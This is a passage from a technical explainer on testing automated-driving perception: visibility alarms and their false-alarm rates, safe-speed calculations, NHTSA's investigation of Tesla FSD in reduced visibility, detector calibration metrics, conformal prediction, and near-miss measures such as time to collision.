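On the Shifts dataset, where the test drives included new cities and rain, sleet or snow, this score had an AUROC of 71.0, compared with 56.8 for the best earlier method. The forecast error alone had an AUROC of 51.0. On Argoverse, the score's AUROC was 71.3 for right turns removed from training, 70.3 for left turns and 79.2 for high speeds.

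The Argoverse results are less reliable than they look, because they varied between runs and unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. The researchers suspect that removing so much data left the model poorly trained. In such a case, a developer would need labelled unfamiliar examples to know whether high or low scores should set off the alarm.

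In a simple driving simulator, the researchers compared 1,000 safe runs with 1,000 that ended in a collision, using the score from one second before impact. The AUROC was 96.1 at intersections, compared with 67.9 for the best alternative, and 95.8 at roundabouts. Calculating the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds. But with only one second of warning, a car travelling at 15 m/s that starts braking at 6 m/s² half a second after the alarm would still hit a stationary obstacle at about 11.6 m/s. The method also needs a tracked path, so it cannot raise an alarm about a vehicle the detector has missed in fog.

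### From AUROC to alarms per hour

An alarm with a good AUROC can still be useless on the road. Suppose its threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and the camera delivers 10 frames a second. The number of false alarms in an hour of clear driving, before any filtering over time, is

0.01 × 10 × 3,600 = 360.

A driver would soon ignore such an alarm, and a car that braked each time would be a danger to the traffic behind it.

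Even this threshold may miss many bad frames. If the scores of clean and degraded frames follow two normal distributions with the same spread, an alarm with an AUROC of 97 catches about 63 per cent of degraded frames at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At a threshold strict enough for one false alarm per hour, it catches about 9 per cent. An alarm with an AUROC of 71 catches only 6 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Real scores will have other distributions, so the tester should measure these shares directly.

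Filtering over time helps if the errors are brief. A system might raise the alarm only after five flagged frames in a row, which would remove almost all false alarms if they were independent from frame to frame. But low sun or a pale wall can affect the image for several seconds. If the 360 flagged frames came in runs of 30, the filter would still let through all 12 false alarms an hour.

The filter also delays correct alarms. Five frames take at least 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 24 m/s travels almost 10 metres. If each foggy frame had an independent 63 per cent chance of being flagged, the wait for five flagged frames in a row would average about 2.4 seconds.

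A useful test report therefore gives the false alarms per hour of clear driving and the delay between the start of bad conditions and the alarm, both measured with the threshold and filter the car will use. The tester should count a run of flagged frames as one alarm. By the same rule as for encounters without failures, 30 hours of clear driving without a false alarm supports a claim of fewer than one false alarm per 10 hours, at 95 per cent confidence.

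### How early the alarm has to come

Suppose a car can detect a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, takes *t* seconds to start braking and then slows at *a*. Its stopping distance, *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*), can be at most *d*, so the highest safe speed is

*v* = −*a* × *t* + √((*a* × *t*)² + 2 × *a* × *d*).

With *d* = 60 metres, *a* = 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, this is −3 + √729 = 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. If a human has to take over and needs 2.5 seconds, the limit is −15 + √945, or about 16 m/s. The table gives the limits for three detection distances and adds a case in which the alert comes one second late:

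| Detection distance | Car brakes by itself (0.5 s) | Driver takes over (2.5 s) | Driver takes over after a late alert (3.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 33 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 57 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 82 km/h | 70 km/h |

These limits assume firm braking on a road with good grip. The distance used must be the one at which the system reliably detects the obstacle, which may be much shorter than the distance at which a person can see it in the video.

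At 24 m/s, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 60 metres before braking, then needs another 48 metres to stop. If the system can detect an obstacle only within 60 metres and waits until then to alert the driver, the car will hit it at full speed. The alert has to come at least two seconds earlier, so the poor visibility itself has to trigger it. Slowing the car as soon as visibility falls gives the driver more time, and a car without a driver can only slow down or stop.

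### The US investigation of Tesla's FSD

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four reported crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area with sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one of them, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

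NHTSA closed this stage on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes. According to the closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes under review did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

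Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Those three crashes might still have happened, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to act on it. Nine crashes are also so few that, even if they were a random sample of such crashes, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent.

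An engineering analysis is a deeper technical investigation, not a finding that the vehicles have a defect. This one covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's camera-only approach, writes that this stage usually takes up to 18 months, after which the regulator either closes the case or seeks a recall.

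### A test sheet for poor visibility

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them would make a good test sheet for any driving system:

| Measurement | Conditions or interval |
|---|---|
| Maximum detection distance | clear and well lit, fog, smoke, glare |
| Maximum classification distance | the same four conditions |
| Accuracy of relative speed | the same four conditions |
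| Recognition time | from the obscurity first coming into view until the system recognises it |
| Decision time | from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage |
| Alert time | from first detection of the poor visibility until the driver gets an alert |
| Handover time | from the alert until the system disengages |
| Vehicle response | any slowing, braking or steering at or before disengagement |
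| Alarm accuracy | true and false alarms, missed and correct silences, at a stated threshold |

The regulator also wants the measured visibility or fog density for conditions that vary in severity, and Tesla has to list any conditions the system cannot recognise.

The times are most useful when the tester adds them up. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when it turns into low sun. The system recognises the glare after 1.5 seconds and alerts the driver 0.5 seconds later, and the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to start braking. The car covers 112 metres in those 4.5 seconds and another 52 metres while braking at 6 m/s². If a stopped car was less than about 165 metres ahead when the glare began, the driver cannot stop in time. Recognising the glare one second sooner would shorten this distance by 25 metres.

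On a test track, the tester can create glare with a strong lamp, produce artificial fog and use a soft target car, while an independent instrument measures visibility. Visibility should drop gradually in some runs and suddenly in others, as at the end of a tunnel, because an alarm that reacts slowly may pass only the gradual test. As in the track tests with novel objects, the tester also needs control runs, here in clear air with and without the target car.

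The test should also cover the design of the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety studies. If a quieter alert made drivers react one second later, the safe speed with a 60-metre detection distance would fall from 57 to 47 km/h. NHTSA has also asked how changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking affected the number of missed detections.

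NHTSA's list doesn't cover every condition. NHTSA counts visibility as reduced only when the car cannot clear the problem itself, and notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. A general test should also include heavy rain, snow and night, since all three lowered detection scores in the weather tests described earlier.

### Tesla's position

Tesla's general defence is that the driver remains responsible. In regulatory and court cases, the company has argued that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), an article about a separate investigation of traffic violations. This argument is weaker when the loss of vision is hidden, because a driver who can see the road well may have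 no way of knowing that the cameras can't.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that radar was adding noise rather than useful information. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results behind this claim and a list of the vehicles that have the feature. It has also asked for background on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

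Some of Tesla's public statements seem to conflict with its warnings to drivers. The regulator's list includes a post by Musk saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and one by Tesla saying that FSD can drive in whiteouts. Tesla has to state whether each post is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

The public cannot see most of Tesla's detailed answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained its requests for redaction. The latest known step is the July request, which Tesla had to answer by 12 August 2026 unless it obtained an extension.

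### What nine crashes cannot show

The nine crashes show that the alarm can fail or come too late on public roads, but not how often this happens, because nobody has published how far Teslas drove with FSD engaged in poor visibility. Nine crashes would be one per 111,000 miles if that distance was 1 million miles, or one per 11 million miles if it was 100 million. Even if the distance were known, the rate would be uncertain because of chance, since a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 4 to 17.

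NHTSA believes the count may also be too low, because Tesla told it that limitations in its data and labelling prevented the company from identifying such crashes consistently. For its new request, NHTSA counts any crash in reduced visibility if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began. This is a sensible rule for other testers, because it includes crashes in which the system handed over control too late for the driver to do anything.

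The crashes also cannot give a miss rate for the alarm, because the crash reports would leave out any drive in which the system recognised fog, alerted the driver in time and nothing happened. The nine cases would look the same whether the alarm worked in 99 per cent of foggy drives or in 50 per cent. They cannot show whether radar would have prevented the crashes, or whether drivers without FSD crash more or less often in the same glare.

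The July request covers monthly mileage by driving mode, including manual driving, from July 2024 onwards. These figures would allow a comparison of overall crash rates, but they would leave out the fatal crash of November 2023 and would not separate fog from clear air. To estimate the crash rate in poor visibility, NHTSA or Tesla would have to match trip logs with weather records and the position of the sun, then count the miles and crashes in those conditions.

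## Checking whether stated uncertainty is correct

An alarm for poor visibility covers the whole scene, but the planner also uses a confidence score for each detected road user and, from some detectors, an error range for its position. If these numbers understate the uncertainty, the car leaves too little room even when no alarm goes off.

The tester checks a detector's confidence and the standard deviation of its position estimates separately, because a detector can pass one check and fail the other. For example, 85 per cent of all detections with a confidence of 0.85 should be real objects. Of all matched detections with a standard deviation of half a metre, 95 per cent should lie within 0.98 metres (1.96 standard deviations) of the labelled position along each axis.

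### Is there an object?

The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error, D-ECE. The tester sorts the detections into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its precision:

D-ECE = Σ (group's share of all detections) × |average confidence − precision|.

Suppose a detector outputs 200 detections at confidence 0.9, of which 170 are correct, and 100 at 0.6, of which 45 are correct. The precisions are 0.85 and 0.45, so

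D-ECE = (200/300) × 0.05 + (100/300) × 0.15 = 0.083.

In snow, the same detector outputs 100 detections at each confidence level, with 60 and 30 correct. The stated confidence is now 0.30 too high in both groups, so the D-ECE is 0.30.

The formula does not show the direction of the error. If 90 per cent of the detections at confidence 0.6 were correct, the gap would also be 0.30, but the detector would be underconfident, and a planner that ignores detections below 0.7 would discard mostly real objects. A test report should therefore show the precision of each group as well as the total.

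The score also depends on the matching rule and the minimum confidence for a box to count, both of which the tester chooses. A stricter matching rule turns correct detections into false ones, as *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) explains. Detectors also output many boxes with confidence close to zero, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that these boxes can dominate the result. If the tester adds 9,800 boxes at confidence 0.01 to the 200 snow detections, and 98 of the added boxes are correct, the D-ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.006, although the 200 detections that matter for driving are as badly calibrated as before.

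Small samples raise the score. With 100 detections at confidence 0.5, a perfectly calibrated detector would still show an average gap of about 0.04 between confidence and accuracy by chance. A detector can therefore look worse calibrated on a small set of fog images than on a large set of clear ones when there is no real difference.

### Where is it?

For positions, the tester divides each error by the standard deviation that came with it:

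*r* = (labelled position − predicted position) / standard deviation.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the standard deviations are right, *r* lies between −1.96 and 1.96 for 95 per cent of objects. The tester repeats this coverage test at other levels. The last column shows what happens if every standard deviation is half as large as it should be:

| Stated coverage | Limit for *r* | Coverage if the standard deviations are right | Coverage if they are half the right size |
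|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.67 | 50% | 26% |
| 80% | ±1.28 | 80% | 48% |
| 95% | ±1.96 | 95% | 67% |

The miscalibration area, MCA, summarises all levels in one number. It is the area between the observed coverage and the stated coverage *p*:

MCA = ∫ |observed coverage − *p*| d*p*, for *p* from 0 to 1.

The MCA runs from 0 to 50 per cent. Standard deviations half the right size give a value of about 20 per cent, and those 5 per cent too small give about 1.6 per cent.

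This test covers only matched detections. Beemelmanns and colleagues use a 2-metre matching limit, so a pedestrian detected 3 metres from her true position counts as both a miss and a false positive. The coverage figure therefore excludes the largest position errors.

Some papers combine the two questions in a location-aware error, LaECE. It scores each matched detection as 1 − d/2, where d is the distance from the label in metres, rather than counting it as fully correct. If confidence and precision are both 0.85 and matched boxes are half a metre off on average, the D-ECE is zero but the LaECE is 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.21. A high LaECE can therefore come from misplaced boxes as well as from wrong confidences.

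### How detectors estimate their position error

To train a detector's variance output, developers typically use this penalty, with *σ*² as the variance:

error² / (2*σ*²) + ln(*σ*²) / 2.

For an error of half a metre, the penalty is lowest (−0.19) when *σ* is also half a metre. It rises to 0.13 if *σ* is 1 metre and to 10.2 if *σ* is 10 centimetres, so the penalty is far larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

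Ensembles and dropout instead estimate uncertainty from disagreement among predictions. For the ensemble, Beemelmanns and colleagues trained six copies of a detector from different random starting points. For dropout, they ran one detector six times on the same input, each time with a random selection of its internal values switched off. They then grouped boxes that seemed to show the same object, discarded any that appeared only once, and used the spread within each group as the variance.

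Both methods did badly on nuScenes. With the camera detector, the position MCA was 29 per cent for the ensemble and 36 per cent for dropout, compared with 4 per cent for the variance output. If all the ensemble's standard deviations were wrong by the same factor, an MCA of 29 per cent would mean they were about a third of the right size. The ensemble also lowered detection accuracy from 38.3 to 33.2 mAP. The researchers blame the grouping step, which merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. Disagreement between the six runs doesn't reflect any error they all share.

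### Repairing the numbers

Recalibration uses a second set of labelled data to adjust a finished detector's outputs. To change a confidence *c*, developers usually start from its log-odds, *ℓ* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)). Temperature scaling divides *ℓ* by a fitted number *T*, then converts the result back into a probability. With *T* = 1.27, the confidence of 0.9 in the example above becomes 0.85, which is right. But 0.6 becomes 0.58, when it should be 0.45. No value of *T* can correct both, because dividing *ℓ* can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

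Platt scaling multiplies *ℓ* and adds a shift. For example, multiplying *ℓ* by 1.08 and subtracting 0.64 changes a confidence of 0.9 to 0.85 and 0.6 to 0.45. Isotonic regression can make the same changes, since it fits a curve of any shape that never falls as confidence rises. It requires more data because it has more numbers to fit. For ten classes, Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted ten temperatures but 1,364 numbers for isotonic regression.

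Variance scaling does the same for positions. If standard deviations are half the right size, multiplying every variance by four corrects them. None of these methods changes where a box is placed or adds a pedestrian the system missed. Like training data, the data used to fit these corrections should come from different drives than the final test data.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in unfamiliar conditions, notes that temperature scaling and similar methods assume that the calibration data come from the same distribution as the test data. In the example, the repaired detector has a D-ECE of zero on the data used for the repair. In snow, it outputs confidences of 0.85 and 0.45 for groups that are 60 and 30 per cent correct, which gives a D-ECE of 0.20. This is lower than 0.30, but still more than twice the error of the unrepaired detector in familiar conditions.

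### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets error ranges without assuming a normal distribution. The split version works as follows:

1. The tester finishes training the detector and sets aside 99 detected pedestrians from 99 other drives.
2. For each one, the tester measures the distance between the detected and the labelled position.
3. The tester sorts the 99 errors and finds the rank for the chosen coverage: (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, rounding up if necessary.
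4. The 95th smallest error becomes the 95 per cent bound for new pedestrians. If it is 1.1 metres, the system draws a circle of that radius around each detected position.

If the new pedestrian comes from the same conditions as the other 99, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely.

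A small set of past errors may not be enough to give a reliable bound on new ones. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) adds an infinite error to the list to stand for the unknown new case. With fewer than 19 past errors, the 95 per cent bound is infinite and therefore unusable. Even with 99, the bound covers 95 per cent of new cases only on average over possible sets of past errors. The coverage from any one set will usually be between 91 and 98 per cent.

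A fixed radius is too large for a pedestrian close to the car and may be too small for one far away. The scaled version divides each past error by the standard deviation the detector gave for it before sorting. If the 95th smallest ratio is 2.4, the radius is 2.4 times the standard deviation, which is 0.48 metres for a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and 1.44 metres for one of 0.6 metres.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, compared the two versions on camera images, setting a range for each of the four coordinates that define a box. With scaling, the enlarged boxes fitted the labelled ones more closely; on KITTI, the average overlap rose from 75.0 to 80.4 per cent. Coverage fell from 75 to 72 per cent.

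The researchers chose 90 per cent coverage for each coordinate, not for the whole box, so the two coverage figures are not necessarily failures. If each of the four coordinates fails 10 per cent of the time, coverage of the whole box is guaranteed to be only at least 60 per cent. To guarantee 90 per cent for the box, each coordinate may fail only 2.5 per cent of the time. Readers should check whether a stated coverage refers to each coordinate or to the whole box.

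### When the conditions change

The conformal guarantee applies only if the new case comes from the same conditions as the cases used to set the bound. Suppose the bound of 1.1 metres came from clear days, errors are roughly normal, and snow doubles them. Coverage then falls from 95 to about 67 per cent, and the planner cannot tell this from the output.

Ries and colleagues include CODA, the set of unusual road objects, as an example of changed conditions. But they appear to have set the error ranges with 80 per cent of the CODA detections and tested them on the other 20 per cent. Although the conditions were unfamiliar to the detector, the conformal step was calibrated on them, so the 70 to 72 per cent coverage doesn't show that the guarantee holds when conditions change after calibration.

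Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a preliminary study, did measure such a failure. They used conformal risk control, a related method that sets the confidence cut-off so that the expected share of missed objects per image stays below a limit. With *n* calibration images, the cut-off must satisfy

(*n* × average miss rate + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

For 99 images and a limit of 20 per cent, the average miss rate on those images can be at most 19.2 per cent. On BDD100K, the miss rate at night was 28 to 36 per cent with the cut-off from clear days. Separate cut-offs for night conditions brought the rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for a planner to brake for.

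The detector also missed 11 to 18 per cent of the objects even when the researchers accepted boxes with a confidence of 0.001, so no cut-off can guarantee a lower miss rate. The car would also have to know which cut-off suits the weather, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from camera images alone.

Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, explain why guaranteeing coverage for each group of cases, such as icy roads, is a compromise. A standard guarantee holds on average over all cases, so coverage can be poor on ice if ice is rare. A guarantee for every individual input is impossible with finite data unless the ranges are uselessly large. A guarantee for each group lies between the two, but it needs calibration data from that group.

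Online versions adjust the range as the car drives. A simple one might add 9.5 centimetres to the radius after each error that exceeds it and subtract 0.5 centimetres after each error that doesn't. The radius stays level on average when 5 per cent of errors exceed it. Marques and Berenson point out that such methods need no calibration set but guarantee coverage only in the long run and over all inputs taken together.

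Meeting a long-run target does little to protect someone crossing the road just as the fog begins. If fog raises the necessary radius from 1 to 2 metres, this rule needs at least 11 errors outside the range before the range is wide enough. It could also meet its long-run target with ranges that are too wide in clear weather and too narrow in fog. The car also needs to know the true positions to measure its errors. It can observe them a few seconds after predicting a path, but it has no labels for its detections on the road.

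### Query2Uncertainty: calibration on nuScenes

Beemelmanns and colleagues added these calibration measures to the nuScenes benchmark and tested ways to correct calibration in two detectors. One, PETR, uses images from six cameras. The other has the same design but uses lidar points, which a network called SECOND processes first. Both detectors represent each of 900 candidate objects with a query, a vector of 256 numbers, and use it to calculate the object's box, confidence and variances.

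The researchers fitted the repairs on 40 per cent of the validation data and tested them on the rest. To test changed conditions, they used five kinds of artificial damage for the cameras and six for the lidar, at three severity levels.

Their own method makes the repair depend on how familiar each query is. A second model learns the distribution of the queries that led to correct detections in training. For a new query, it calculates a density, which is high if the query resembles those and low if it doesn't. With *z* as the difference from the average density in the calibration data, measured in standard deviations, the temperature becomes

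*T*(*z*) = *T* × (1 + *γ* × tanh(*s* × *z*)),

where *s* is fitted and *γ* limits the change. The same kind of factor multiplies the variances. For isotonic regression, the method first combines confidence and density into one number, then fits the curve to that.

With *γ* = 0.2 and a starting temperature of 1, density can lower a confidence of 0.90 to no lower than 0.86. For the camera detector's variances, *γ* is 0.3, so a standard deviation can grow by at most 14 per cent. If snow doubled the errors, this correction would be far too small. All the fitted numbers also come from familiar data, so they don't show how much a low density should matter in snow.

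These are the D-ECE results in per cent, with a separate repair for each class:

| | Cameras, familiar | Cameras, changed | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The corresponding figures for position, as MCA in per cent, are:

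| | Cameras, familiar | Cameras, changed | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Variance scaling | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Variance scaling with density | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Ordinary isotonic regression produced most of the improvement in confidence. In changed conditions it lowered the camera detector's D-ECE by 5.6 points, and adding density lowered it by another 0.2. Fitting each class separately helped much more than adding density, since a single isotonic curve for all classes left an error of 12.0 instead of 7.4. Density helped most with lidar positions, where it lowered the MCA from 5.3 to 4.0. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

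No repair kept its accuracy when the conditions changed. After isotonic regression, the D-ECE was more than twice as high in changed conditions as in familiar ones for the cameras, and almost four times as high for the lidar. The camera detector's LaECE stayed above 22 per cent with every repair, probably in large part because the detector often misplaced its boxes.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The D-ECE was 10.1 per cent without repair, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with density added, so density helped more here than with artificial damage. The position MCA was 10.1 per cent without repair, 8.6 with variance scaling and 8.4 with density. That last figure is more than twice the 3.5 per cent that the same repair achieved under artificial damage, although Beemelmanns and colleagues describe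 the result as robust because geometry varies little between places. The detector was also trained on fewer drives, so the new city may not be the only cause of the higher error.

Calculating the densities took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. A simpler density model took 0.6 milliseconds and did almost as well, with a D-ECE of 7.4 compared with 7.2 for the cameras in changed conditions. All of these scores are open-loop and don't measure the effect on collisions.

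### Good averages, bad conditions

Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel out when a tester pools different conditions. Suppose 1,000 detections all have a confidence of 0.8. In clear weather, 750 of 900 are correct, and in fog, 50 of 100 are. Overall, 800 of 1,000 are correct and the D-ECE is zero, although the detector is overconfident by 30 percentage points in fog.

The average gain from density in the Beemelmanns study also conceals losses. This is the camera detector's D-ECE for each kind of damage:

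| | Snow | Fog | Motion blur | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 7.5 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 6.5 |

Using density made the confidences worse in fog and motion blur, and most of its average gain came from dark conditions. For the lidar detector, it raised the D-ECE in snow from 7.4 to 9.0. On this evidence, a developer who expects mainly fog would do better with the ordinary correction.

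A miscalibrated model can also be underconfident. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the probability that each box is real, and its average calibration error on BDD100K was only 0.11 percentage points. But in real fog from another dataset, 17 per cent of the boxes that it rated at about 9 per cent were real. The system keeps a box if its estimated probability is at least 1 / (1 + *λ*), where *λ* is the number of false alarms the user will accept to avoid one miss. For *λ* = 10, the cut-off is 9.1 per cent, so in fog the system would discard some boxes that it should keep.

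The tester should therefore break calibration down by weather, distance and class, as with the baseline scores.

### Pedestrians the detector never found

The D-ECE doesn't count missed pedestrians, because a missed pedestrian has no confidence score. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians, and the detector outputs 60 detections at confidence 0.9, of which 54 are correct. Its D-ECE is zero, even though it missed 46 people. If it outputs only 20 detections at night at the same confidence, and 18 are correct, its D-ECE is still zero, even though it missed 82 people.

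Choosing a detector by calibration error alone can favour one that misses more people. In weather tests by Mahin and colleagues, the calibration error of YOLOv8m improved from 0.020 on clear days to 0.014 at night, but the share of people it found fell from 54 to 32 per cent. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, had a much worse calibration error at night, 0.256, yet found 39 per cent of the people. It also produced far more false detections.

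Position coverage has the same gap. If a detector finds 70 per cent of pedestrians and its ranges contain the true positions of 95 per cent of those it finds, only 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5 per cent of all pedestrians are inside a range that the planner can use. The tester can report this figure by counting every labelled pedestrian and treating each miss as a position outside the range. The figure is most useful when it counts only people within the car's stopping distance and applies the confidence cut-off that the car will use on the road.

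## Finding and scoring near misses

Detection scores give the same weight to missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement as to missing one in the car's path. To find the errors that could have caused a crash, testers examine whole encounters instead of single detections, starting with near misses. A count of near misses means little unless the report gives the measure of danger and the threshold for counting an encounter as a near miss.

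### Three measures of danger

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until contact if both road users keep their present speed and course. For a car approaching something straight ahead,

TTC = gap / closing speed.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the other entering it. If a pedestrian clears the car's lane and the car passes the same spot 0.8 seconds later, the PET is 0.8 seconds.

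Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid contact. If the other road user's speed doesn't change,

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap).

Each measure misses some dangerous encounters. TTC is infinite when the road users are not on a collision course, so it misses a car following 5 metres behind a lorry at the same speed, or a cyclist passing 20 centimetres from the car's side. The simple formula works only along a line, so junctions need a two-dimensional version. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) draws lines from the corners of each vehicle in the direction of relative motion and takes the shortest distance to the other vehicle.

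PET is undefined when one car follows another, because their paths don't cross. It can also make an emergency stop look safe. If the car stops just short of a pedestrian and then waits, several seconds pass before it crosses her path. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) note in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that observed PET is available only after the event, so a car can't use it to decide when to brake.

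Required deceleration is zero when the gap isn't closing, so it also misses the car behind the lorry. It doesn't account for steering, and it is of little use for an oncoming car, since one driver's braking can't prevent a head-on collision if the other keeps coming.

Pedestrians are a particular problem for TTC because they can change direction suddenly. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several measures identify critical pedestrians in simulated traffic. TTC had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of 0.03. The study appears to have counted pedestrians as critical if they could have reached the car's path by turning towards it, whereas TTC assumes they keep walking as before. The low recall therefore doesn't mean TTC missed 97 per cent of the pedestrians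 the car would have hit.

### One encounter with two detection times

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 12 metres ahead. The TTC is 12 / 10 = 1.2 seconds, and the required deceleration is 100 / 24 = 4.2 m/s². If the system detects the obstacle half a second later, the gap is 7 metres, the TTC is 0.7 seconds, and the required deceleration is 100 / 14 = 7.1 m/s².

These figures assume that the car brakes at the moment of detection. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, first subtract the distance covered during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The two results then become 5.6 and 12.5 m/s². They set the limit of emergency braking at 10 m/s², so in this example braking hard would prevent a collision, but not after the extra half-second.

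When the other road user's speed is constant, required deceleration also equals closing speed / (2 × TTC), so encounters that a TTC threshold treats as equally dangerous can require very different braking. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a car closing at 2 m/s in a car park must brake at 0.7 m/s², while one closing at 20 m/s must brake at 6.7 m/s².

### How thresholds change the count

Kaul and colleagues use these levels:

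| Level | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | over 3 s | under 2 m/s² |
| Moderate | 2–3 s | 2–4 m/s² |
| Critical | 1–2 s | 4–6 m/s² |
| Imminent | under 1 s | over 6 m/s² |

The encounter above is, on both measures, critical with the earlier detection and imminent with the later one. Other researchers use different thresholds. Liu and colleagues describe 1.5 seconds as a common TTC threshold for safety-critical encounters, and Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, found thresholds between 1 and 4 seconds in earlier work.

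Four invented encounters show the effect:

| Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.2 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 25 m/s | 2.0 s | 6.3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 8 m/s | 2.5 s | 1.6 m/s² |

Counting events with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds gives two near misses, and raising the threshold to 3 seconds gives four. Counting events with a required deceleration above 4 m/s² also gives two, but only one of them has a TTC below 1.5 seconds.

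In real data, too, TTC can be high even when a car needs to brake hard. Kaul and colleagues ran three detectors on nuScenes and calculated how hard the car would have had to brake for each object the detectors missed. In 3,237 cases, it would have had to brake at more than 3 m/s². In 42 per cent of these, the TTC never fell below 2 seconds, and in 32 per cent it was above 4 seconds.

One reason is that their braking calculation includes the other vehicle's acceleration, which TTC ignores. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 20 metres behind another at 18 m/s, so the TTC is 10 seconds. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 27 metres. The car behind then has 47 metres to stop. It covers 6 metres during its reaction time, so it must brake at 4.9 m/s² to stop in the remaining 41.

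The rule for deciding whether two road users could collide has an even larger effect. Kaul and colleagues compared a broad check, which covers every position the vehicles could reach with moderate acceleration, with a narrow one, which projects a single path for each vehicle. Switching from the broad check to the narrow one reduced the number of missed objects kept from 12,446 to 303, and the number rated critical or imminent from 2,946 to 47.

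Neither check uses lanes or a map. Of the missed cars that the broad check rated critical or worse, about 90 per cent were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The narrow check excludes most of these cars but can also exclude one that is about to turn into the path. A report should therefore give the count for several thresholds and the rule used to decide which paths could meet.

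### From driving logs to a replay

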